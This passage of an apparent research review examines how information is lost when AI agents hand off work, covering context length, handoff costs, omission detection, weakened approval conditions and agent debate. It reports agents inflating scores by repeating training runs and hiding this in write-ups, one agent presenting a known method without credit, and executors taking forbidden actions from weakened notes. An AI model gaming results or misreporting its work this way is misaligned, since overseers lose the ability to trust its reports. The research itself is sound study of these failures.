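At 100 tokens, models had too little room to reason usefully. With larger budgets, the single agent stayed about four points ahead of the sequential team but had almost no lead over debate. On the harder question set, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with debate than with one ordinary agent at every budget from 500 tokens up. That comparison may have been uneven, because the Gemini models tended to stop well short of their budget in a single call and wrote more reasoning when the work was spread over several.

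Some of the sequential team's errors were losses of the kind this theory describes. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly alone but not as a team. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. Single agents lost the right answer in the same way on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

Tran and Kiela also corrupted the text that Qwen3-30B read. The single agent was still ahead when 30 percent of the tokens were replaced by random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better when 70 percent were replaced. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. So a sequential team can outperform a single agent when the model uses its context badly enough, though random tokens are a poor imitation of a long work history.

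### When the full record makes things worse

In practice, a short message can work better than the record it came from. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, choose its next action in several kinds of task. Besides its own limited view, the model received either nothing, the full context, or a short message from a larger model that had read the full context.

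| Test | Own view only | Full context | Message from larger model | Message from same small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (code) | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| ToolSandbox (tool use) | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 91.7% |

On ContextBench, the full context contained everything in the message and more, yet it cut the small model's accuracy by more than half. The inequality concerns an ideal reader, so this result does not contradict it. On ToolSandbox, the small model already had most of the information it needed, and the larger model's messages made it perform worse.

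Xie and colleagues also prove that, for some tasks, some limited readers can make perfect decisions from the full record but do little better than guessing between two options when given a shorter message that contains all the relevant information. Chu and Shen saw a mild version of this. When they sent a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact code, Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it needed eight times as much room for reasoning to get all 25.

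Context rot can be severe even without deliberate damage to the text. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of context as with a short context. A long context can also impair one part of a task while leaving another intact. In the paper's own trial, gpt-oss-20b was given arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated text. Wrong answers stayed at around 5 percent, but the share of replies without the answer line requested at the start rose from zero to 25.5 percent. Most of those replies still contained the correct number.

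Dividing the work can help a lot in such cases. Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that included a task with investors' transactions buried in long price tables. GPT-5 scored 57.0 by answering repeatedly and taking the most common answer. It scored 96.5, at a slightly higher cost, when experts divided the work so that separate agents handled each investor's transactions. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points. GPT-4o barely improved even with the expert design, so a fresh context does little for a model that cannot do the individual steps.

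### Long contexts against handoffs

Anchan and Sen's model puts both costs in the same units. A task has *L* steps. Its instructions take up *c*₀ tokens and each step adds *k* more, so a single agent has *c*₀ + *kt* tokens in its context at step *t*. If a step fails with probability *ε*, its log-loss is *g* = −ln(1 − *ε*). Log-losses add up where probabilities of success multiply, so the total log-loss gives the chance that every step succeeds. In the simplest version, log-loss rises in a straight line with the number of tokens *c*:

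*g* = *g*₀ + *λc*.

The alternative is to give each step to a fresh agent that starts from a summary of *s* tokens. Each agent's context stays at *c*₀ + *s* + *k* tokens however long the task is, but every handoff adds *h*, the extra log-loss from starting with a summary after adjusting for the difference in context length.

At step *t*, the single agent's longer context costs it an extra *λ*(*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*). Adding this up from step 2 to step *L* and subtracting the *L* − 1 handoffs gives the advantage of splitting:

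*D*(*L*) = (*L* − 1)(½*λkL* − *λs* − *h*).

This is positive when *L* is greater than 2(*h* + *λs*) ÷ (*λk*), so the shortest task for which splitting pays has

*L*\* = floor(2(*h* + *λs*) ÷ (*λk*)) + 1

steps, or two if the formula gives one. The cost of a long context grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the cost of handoffs grows only in proportion to it. If context length makes no difference, *λ* is zero and splitting never pays, which is the conclusion that Tran and Kiela and Ao and colleagues reach.

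Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400 and a summary takes 300. They set *g*₀ = 0.002, *λ* = 0.000005 and *h* = 0.02, values chosen to be plausible and not measured. A fresh agent then fails on about 1 percent of steps, while a single agent fails on about 5 percent by the 22nd transaction and 19 percent by the 100th. The formula gives

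2(0.02 + 0.0015) ÷ 0.002 = 21.5,

so splitting pays from 22 transactions. If each handoff cost 0.05 instead, it would pay only from 52.

At the crossover, neither method is reliable. With these numbers, both complete a ledger of 22 transactions without error about 52 percent of the time. For 100 transactions, the single agent almost never succeeds and the chain succeeds about 5 percent of the time. Handing over after every transaction is too often. The best number of steps per agent in a long task is about

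√(2*h* ÷ (*λk*)) ≈ 4.5,

and with five transactions per agent, the chain completes 100 transactions about 16 percent of the time.

### Small losses over long chains

In this model, each handoff multiplies the chance of success by *e*^(−*h*). With one step per agent, the chance of completing the whole task is therefore at most

*e*^(−(*L* − 1)*h*).

If *h* = 0.02, a loss of about 2 percent per handoff, the chance over 100 steps is *e*^(−1.98), or about 14 percent, even if no agent makes a mistake of its own. To keep a 90 percent chance over a million steps, *h* would have to be about one ten-millionth.

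The bound assumes that one failed step ruins the task and that nobody repairs the failed step. These assumptions fit a ledger in which every entry must be right, but they fit Liu's chains less well because agents there could rediscover lost facts.

### A measured test

Anchan and Sen also tested the model with gpt-oss-20b on generated ledgers. Some transactions cancelled or released an earlier one identified only by number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note. A single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7 percent with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71 percent with more than 36,000.

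To measure the handoff cost, Anchan and Sen ran 12 transactions and then ran the next five twice, once with the full history and once from a note. Agents that started from notes of the length used in the main test failed on 2.0 percent of steps, compared with 5.2 percent for agents that kept the history. The benefit of the shorter context outweighed the harm from the missing information. After correcting for context length, they put the handoff cost at 0.036.

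They predicted from these measurements that splitting would help with ledgers of 10 or more transactions. They then ran 100 ledgers at each of three lengths, with five transactions per agent in the split version. The first two result columns leave out percentage fees, which are wrong whenever an earlier balance was wrong. Each cell gives the success rate of one agent, then of the split version.

| Transactions | Predicted | Observed | Final balance correct |
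|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46%, 61% | 50%, 69% | 49%, 64% |
| 50 | 1%, 27% | 6%, 24% | 4%, 18% |
| 100 | 0%, 7% | 0%, 11% | 0%, 10% |

The split version won at every length, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction. This is good evidence that growing context can do more harm than handoffs. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because no run was at or below the predicted crossover, where a single agent should do at least as well. The crossover is also uncertain, and its range was 6 to 27 transactions when Anchan and Sen resampled their data. The range for the harm from handoffs was −0.10 to 0.18, which includes zero. They also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete.

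The test covered one small model, set to reason only briefly, on one task. Both versions had the same token limit for each transaction, but the split version used extra tokens to write its notes, which doubled the text it generated at 20 transactions.

Unlike in most handoffs, the writers also did not have to work out which facts their successors would need. Anchan and Sen told each writer to include the balance, every open hold and the last 12 transactions, and no transaction referred back more than 12 steps. In the database example, nobody had told the checker to report on the backup. The measured loss of 0.036 probably underestimates the loss in tasks where the writer has to judge what matters.

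### A million steps without an error

A handoff that passes on everything relevant can support a very long chain. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves one disk at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly.

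Each agent made one move. It received the positions of all the disks, the previous move and a description of the strategy, and returned its move and the new positions. At each step, several agents answered independently until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong.

If each vote is correct with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing correctly with a lead of *k* votes (here *k* is the lead, not tokens per step) is

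1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*).

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per step. The chance of completing the puzzle is then about 99.9 percent. Without voting, a chain with an error rate of one in a thousand would almost certainly fail within the first ten thousand moves.

Voting corrects random slips, but it cannot restore missing information. In the task Meyerson and colleagues used, the right move depends only on what each agent received, not on the half-million moves before it, so almost nothing is lost in the handoff. For most work that agents do, nobody can specify in advance everything the next agent will need. If three planners voted on the checker's report, all three would probably vote to go ahead, because none of them would have seen the backup log.

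## How the next reader treats what is missing

A reader who comes across a gap in a report may ask the writer, search for the answer, guess, or assume that the writer would have mentioned anything serious. In the database example, the planner in effect did the last of these. It could have noticed that the checker's report did not mention a backup and asked about it. Whether its assumption was reasonable depends on how the checker usually writes its reports.

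### What silence should tell a reader

Economists worked out in the early 1980s what a fully rational reader would conclude from silence. In one of the models in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) reached a similar result.

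Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the number and wants the buyer to guess high. The seller can prove the number or stay silent, but cannot lie. If the buyer took silence to mean average quality and guessed 3, every seller with a 4 or a 5 would speak up. Silence would then come only from sellers with a 1, 2 or 3, so the buyer should lower the guess to 2. Sellers with a 3 would then speak up, the guess would fall to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would speak up as well. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by speaking, so the buyer should guess 1 when the seller is silent. Economists call this *unraveling*. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) summarizes it by saying that a receiver (here, the buyer) who assumes the worst makes concealment unprofitable.

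By this reasoning, the planner should treat an unmentioned backup as a failed one, but the argument assumes that the seller knows the quality and that the buyer is sure the seller knows it. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common finding in later models is that unraveling fails when nobody can be sure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none. Handoffs often fit this description. A checker that never opened the backup log would write the same three sentences as one that read the log and dropped the result. Every step of the unraveling argument also depends on the writer responding to a suspicious reader by disclosing what is missing, which a writer can't do if it doesn't know it has left something out.

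The reader then has to judge silence by the writer's habits. Suppose, as before, that backups fail on 5 percent of nights. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the checker mentions a successful backup and *r*₀ the chance that it mentions a failed one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a failure when the report does not mention the backup is

*P*(failed | silence) = 0.05(1 − *r*₀) ÷ (0.05(1 − *r*₀) + 0.95(1 − *r*₁)).

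If the checker always mentions successful backups, silence means that the backup failed. If it never mentions backups, silence gives the planner no information, and the chance of failure stays at 5 percent. A checker that reports mainly problems might mention nine failures in ten but only one success in ten. Silence then lowers the chance of failure to about 0.6 percent, so the planner is right to treat it as evidence that the backup worked.

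With the harms assumed earlier, 1 unit for postponing the move and 10 for moving without a backup, the planner should postpone once the chance of failure exceeds 10 percent. If the checker never mentions failures, the planner should postpone on silence only when the checker mentions successes on more than about 53 percent of nights. A planner could estimate that rate after reading many of the checker's reports, but not from a single report by a newly started subagent.

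The formula also assumes that the planner has thought of backups. In the sellers' game, the buyer knows that the seller is hiding a number, but the reader of a handoff first has to think of the question.

### People infer too little from silence

People don't fully carry out the unraveling argument even when they know what kind of information is hidden. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play a version of the sellers' game for 45 rounds. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the actual number.

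If people reasoned as the theory requires, senders would reveal every number above 1. They revealed about 95 percent of the 4s and 5s but withheld most of the 2s. Withholding a 2 was more profitable than revealing it, because receivers tended to guess too high when the number was hidden. When asked what they thought senders were doing, receivers knew that almost nobody revealed a 1, but they underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was one of these. Many people who guessed too high as receivers still took advantage of the same mistake when they were senders.

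Practice without feedback did not correct the mistake. Players' behaviour did not reach the predicted outcome within 45 rounds, even if they switched between the two roles. It eventually did when they switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Giving players general figures late in the session on how often senders revealed each number was not enough.

Someone who reads an agent's summary usually gets less feedback than these players did, because a reader who accepts the summary without opening the source will rarely find out what it left out. If the result carries over, seeing particular omissions repeatedly would help readers more than a general warning that summaries omit details. However, the senders hid numbers on purpose and for money, so the receivers should have assumed the worst. A reader who assumed the worst about every gap in an agent's report would stop a lot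 of sound work.

### Whether models notice a gap

Finding a gap is easiest for a reader who can compare the text with the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked which elements were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. The F1 score penalises a model for overlooking missing elements and for listing elements that were not removed.

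The best model at finding missing lines, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched on, averaged 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40.0 on the software changes. The researchers then asked three models to find lines added to a document instead. All three scored nearly 99.5 on poems, compared with about 30 to 74 for missing lines, and at least 86.2 on software changes.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. The model can attend to an added line, but a missing line leaves no text to attend to. When the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed something, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also tells the model where to look. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern for handoffs that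 lack a single decisive fact.

The models in *AbsenceBench* are from early 2025 or before, and later ones have probably improved on tasks where they can compare two texts line by line. Comparing a summary with its source is harder, because a good summary leaves out most of the source and rewords the rest. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using pairs of medical consultation notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact established in the consultation, and in 202, one note contained an added or altered fact. A judge model read the transcript and scored each note.

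The researchers counted how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Across eight ways of prompting a GPT model, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. When assessing a single note, as in ordinary use, the best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3 percent of notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of complete ones. The researchers switched off the judges' reasoning to match the costs that companies accept for this kind of check. A Gemini model also did worse on missing facts than on added or altered ones, but it did better than the GPT model on single notes, flagging about 20 percent of those with omissions and at most 3.6 percent of complete ones.

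Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. When they had a system first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, it flagged 24.6 percent of notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of complete ones. When they put the same procedure in a single prompt and also let the model reason, it flagged 36.9 and 6.2 percent. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions, and both required the transcript, while the planner had no comparable source.

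Stronger models may just be more willing to suggest that something is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers, some with a wrong item and some missing a right one. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrong items six to seven times as often as missing ones. When a list lacked two items, they found 10 to 15 percent of them, yet they proposed about one addition per list even when the list was complete. A leading model caught wrong items only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as often as missing ones. The paper attributes this smaller gap to a greater willingness to add items, not to a better ability to find the missing ones. A planner with the same tendency might ask about the backup, but along with many other questions, most of them unnecessary.

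### Asking, searching and going ahead

Agents often don't ask about missing information even when they can. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each completed 100 sessions of office tasks that lacked some necessary information, and they had a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through the work and Claude's came 50 percent through, so much of the earlier work could already have relied on a guess. The tasks came from *LHAW* (2026), which concludes that agents cannot reliably recognise missing information or judge when a question is worth the interruption.

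The kind of missing information makes a large difference. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or made vague one of three things: the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the constraints on what the agent may do. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and tool calls, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the runs with full information and those with one kind missing.

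| Missing information | Asked for clarification | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that doesn't know its goal can't get far, so it tends to ask or stop. Agents without the context used over 50% more tokens than with full information, probably because they were searching for the right files and sources, and still finished only a fifth of the tasks. Without the constraints, agents finished about as often as with full information and rarely asked questions.

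Summaries tend to keep the facts needed for the next step and lose the phrases that limit how to use them. A reader can take the next step without knowing those limits, so these common omissions are among the ones readers are least likely to ask about.

The 4.7 percent in the last row shows how much the agents' good behaviour in the full version depended on having the rules in writing. It does not show that the agents were reckless, because Huang and colleagues removed the rules but still scored the agents by them, and placed tools that broke the rules among the ordinary ones. In one task, the full version labelled two files as private or secret, while a version with blurred constraints presented them as material for validating the result. An agent that opens one of these files in the blurred version has made a reasonable guess from what it was told.

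Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked and replaced its result with the same system's average result on the same task with full information. They left the other runs unchanged, since answers can't help an agent that doesn't ask. On this estimate, success would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing.

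How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. With NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with missing or blurred information, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three harnesses. A company that builds an agent can therefore influence how often it asks without changing the model.

The finished work may not show what the agent did to produce it. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 12 reports on web traffic, half with full information and half with blurred constraints. All 12 were identical to the last character, so someone who checked only the reports could not have known that the agent had opened the secret files in some runs.

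### When the note plays a condition down

In *AM-Bench*, the reader had no sign of the missing rule. A handoff can also mention a condition but make it seem safe to ignore, like the note that called a missing security approval a formality. Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials of this kind, with tasks such as exporting customer data or changing audit logs. After the reviewing agent had identified the condition, a writing agent wrote the handoff, and an executor that could not see the original policy chose an action from a fixed list.

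The researchers scored the note on whether it still made the forbidden action depend on meeting the unmet requirement, and separately scored the action only on whether the executor chose something the policy forbade. The table gives both results for the main styles of handoff.

| Style of handoff | How it treated the condition | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | Passed it on as it stood | 0% | 0% |
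| Compression with fixed fields | Shortened it but kept the structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Precedent | Cited a similar case or an earlier exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Plan first | Fitted it into a plan already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated reassurance | Described the risk as low several times | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Deferred responsibility | Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
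| Multi-step compression | Summarised it several times over | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Multi-step compression damaged almost every note, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as deferring responsibility. One likely reason is that a note that defers responsibility gives the executor an argument for going ahead, whereas a compressed note may only be vague. The compressed notes also kept the permitted alternative, such as requesting approval, in 46 percent of cases. When the researchers added only that alternative to a set of damaged notes, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 81.2 to 10.9 percent. An executor that knows of a safe alternative will often take it, even without understanding why it has to stop.

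Across all styles, including direct statements, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with thinking enabled, weakened or lost 64.8 percent of the conditions and took forbidden actions in 58.3 percent of trials. GPT-5.4-mini weakened or lost 22.7 percent of the conditions but never took a forbidden action, so someone who checked only its actions would miss the weakened and lost conditions.

### Safe actions from damaged notes

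The gap between the two measures also appeared when the researchers varied how heavily the writer compressed the note. Light summaries weakened or lost the condition in 25 percent of cases, but no executor took a forbidden action, so a test that looked only at actions would have missed these losses. Ordinary handoffs weakened or lost the condition in every note, and executors took forbidden actions in 54.2 percent of trials. More aggressive compression raised that rate to around 80 percent, though the share of damaged notes could not rise any further.

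Sun and colleagues separated the effect of the note from the effect of its reader by taking 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and running each one twice with each of several versions of the note. With the original notes, the executor recognised that something was blocking the action in 6.2 percent of runs and took the forbidden action in 85.2 percent. When the researchers restored all four parts of the condition, including the instruction to stop and the permitted alternative, the executor recognised the block in 99.2 percent of runs and never took the forbidden action. When they restored everything except the instruction to stop, it recognised the block in 40.6 percent of runs and took the forbidden action in 7.0 percent. When they left out any one of the other three parts instead, it never took the forbidden action.

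To repair the note, the researchers added the missing facts, updated its status fields and, when they restored the permitted alternative, made it the recommended action. An executor could have behaved safely just by following the recommendation, so the fall to zero doesn't show that it reasoned from the restored facts to the right decision. The high rate of recognition suggests that it also noticed the block.

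The researchers then left the damaged notes unchanged and changed the executor's instructions. When they told it to check whether the information it could see authorised the action, forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent. A stricter instruction lowered them to zero, as did showing the executor the result of a permission lookup. But 95.3 percent of the notes were as damaged as before. Because an executor can avoid forbidden actions even when its notes are damaged, a safe result is weak evidence that the handoff preserved the condition.

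This matters whenever a note has more than one reader. Suppose the executor in the database example always looks for a fresh backup before it starts. It would refuse to run the scripts at 22:00, and the company would lose only an evening. But the checker's report would still describe the move as ready. The executor's check would not protect another agent that used the report to schedule a second attempt, or an auditor who used it to reconstruct the night's events.

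Sun and colleagues' percentages don't show how often agents weaken conditions in ordinary work. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions, and the researchers prompted the writers to use each style of handoff. In the multi-step compression, one model produced the whole sequence of summaries in a single response, so the test didn't use an actual chain of agents. Small trials, with eight runs for each combination, showed a similar pattern in AutoGen and LangGraph, two common frameworks for building teams of agents.

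The scoring of the notes is more dependable. Five other models judged 240 of them without knowing which style each one came from, and their majority judgment matched the original scoring of the overall condition in 93 percent of cases. Agreement was lower, at 65 percent, on whether a note still identified who was responsible.

### People as readers of agents' reports

Evidence about how people respond to gaps in AI-written text is mostly indirect. The players in the disclosure game were interpreting other people's silence, and they knew what was hidden. In a more closely related study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The judge models, by contrast, were worse at finding omissions than wrong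 statements, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different. The physicians' results also cover only detection, so they don't show how much a missing qualification changes a person's later decisions.

Research reports written by agents give a detailed example of what people have to do to find an omission. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and had to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's brought no improvement.

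The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. In its working notes, Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both agents also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue".

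A small calculation shows why the reader needed to know about the repeated runs. Suppose a method has no effect and its scores are normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A reader who learns only the best score will credit the method with a 1.5-point gain, while one who also knows there were ten runs will expect about that much from luck. The score is accurate in both cases, and even a careful reader could not discover the other nine runs from it.

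The researchers found the omissions because they had the full record. They had to check every result and read the transcripts, which showed that both agents had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. This work takes much of the time that the agents were supposed to save. A manager who received only the write-up would, like the planner, have a plausible account and no transcript.

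Epoch's researchers later ran the test with GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the provided code for the name "SDPO". Its write-up did not mention SDPO or any other earlier work. The researchers recognised the method because they had chosen it as their point of comparison, but a reader who had never heard of SDPO could easily have thought Astra invented it.

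## Debate and group discussion among agents

A planner that has only the checker's report cannot find out what the backup log contains. In a group, another agent may have read the log or may ask why the report doesn't mention a backup. Multi-agent debate relies on this mutual correction. It can fail if the agent with a decisive fact never mentions it, or if the others accept a plausible but flawed argument.

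### How a debate works

In most experiments, several agents, often copies of the same model, first answer a question independently. Each agent then receives the others' answers and reasons, along with its own earlier response, and writes a new answer. After one or more of these rounds, a program counts the final answers and chooses the most common one.

Suppose three agents must decide whether a database move can go ahead tonight. Two answer "go" because the scripts passed and the disk has space. The third answers "wait" because it read in the backup log that last night's backup failed. If it tells the other two about the failure, they have a good reason to change their answers. If it writes only that the move seems risky, they have no new fact to consider, and the third agent may join the majority in the next round.

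Taking a majority vote helps even without discussion. If five agents choose between two answers and each is independently right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time. Agents also tend to improve on a second attempt. A fair test of debate therefore compares it with a vote on the first answers and with *self-reflection*, in which each agent reconsiders its answer without seeing anyone else's.

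### Decisive facts that nobody mentions

In 1985, the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced a group task called a *hidden profile*. The facts that all members share favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining the facts that each member holds alone. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis of such experiments by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. Groups talked much more about shared facts than about those only one member knew, and they found the right answer less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

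Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for AI agents. In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate a village. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels stocked with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has a usable school with little privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it but not the driveway. North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

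- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together, the first two facts mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the last two mean that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. None of the four facts is enough on its own, and the river level may even sound reassuring to an agent that doesn't know about the dam. An agent that mentions only what seems important to it may therefore leave out a fact that the group needs to rule out a route.

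Li and colleagues gave this task and two others to groups of four GPT-4.1 agents and to groups of four people, 96 in all, who chatted for 15 minutes. The table shows the share of members who chose the right option.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both the human groups and the AI groups, but both still did much worse than their members could with all the facts. People shared or used their facts somewhat better than the agents did, even though they were worse at the task when they had all the facts.

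Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with the facts divided among their agents averaged 30.1 percent after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. Some of this gap comes from how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 generated most of them, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with one agent's share. This selection leads to low scores before discussion and high scores with all the facts, but it doesn't determine how much discussion helps. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1 percent, compared with 98.1 percent for the same model with all the facts. For GPT-5-Nano, discussion made almost no difference. The newest models in the paper, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, date from 2025, so the averages may understate what groups of late-2026 models can do.

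The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, and accuracy rose to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents therefore failed mainly because of what they chose to say. The instructions limited each message to one or two sentences and did not mention that other agents had different information, so agents had little room for facts and no particular reason to think their own were new. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy on the three tasks to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent.

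More rounds of discussion did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 10.8 percent after five rounds to 23.3 percent after 15, but fell to 13.3 percent after 20. In weaker groups, agents often agreed on East Town before anyone had shared the private facts. Members of the best groups were more likely to point out that a fact was new to them and to ask what else the others knew.

Discussion generally helped larger groups less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four and only 0.6 in groups of seven. However, groups of six did better than groups of five, and each of the three largest sizes had only five tasks. A larger group also has to combine more facts, because every member holds one that the group needs. A company that splits an investigation among more subagents creates the same difficulty if each one reports only what looks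 important from its own part.

Under a short discussion plan, each agent had to spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the same 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 80.0 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 72.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 4.3 to 74.3 percent. The gain on a typical task is probably smaller, because the starting scores on these tasks were unusually low. In ordinary discussion across the whole benchmark, Flash scored 55.0 percent and Flash-Lite 39.4 percent.

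### Human groups with an AI facilitator

An AI system can also try to draw out missing facts from people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three people choose the best of three job candidates. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone in the group saw four of them, and each member saw two more that the others did not. In some groups, GPT-5 followed the chat, summarised it, prompted quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when the group agreed quickly. It did not know any of the ratings.

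All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 percent of groups without a facilitator and 56.5 percent of groups with one, whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Better sharing of facts explains only part of the difference. Groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings of the best candidate, compared with 2.3 when the facilitator addressed everyone and 1.9 when it wrote privately. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is not statistically clear, yet the groups that received private messages did just as well as those addressed together. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to be unanimous, and the researchers counted only unanimous choices as correct, so some of the gain may come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one.

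*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 281 groups of five people chose a host city for a sporting event. Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups did, but only 23 percent of them chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of the unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance. If groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, about 60 percent would have chosen the best city in both conditions. Groups seemed to give more weight to information about the city that had looked best to each member at the start than to information about the others.

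The tasks may explain why the two results differ. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most top ratings, so a newly mentioned rating had an obvious use. Alsobay and colleagues left people to decide how to weigh humidity against friendly residents. The facilitators also differed. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds, while GPT-5 wrote when it judged that a message would help. In real decisions, people usually have to weigh the facts for themselves, so a group can hear a decisive fact and still give it too little weight.

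### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

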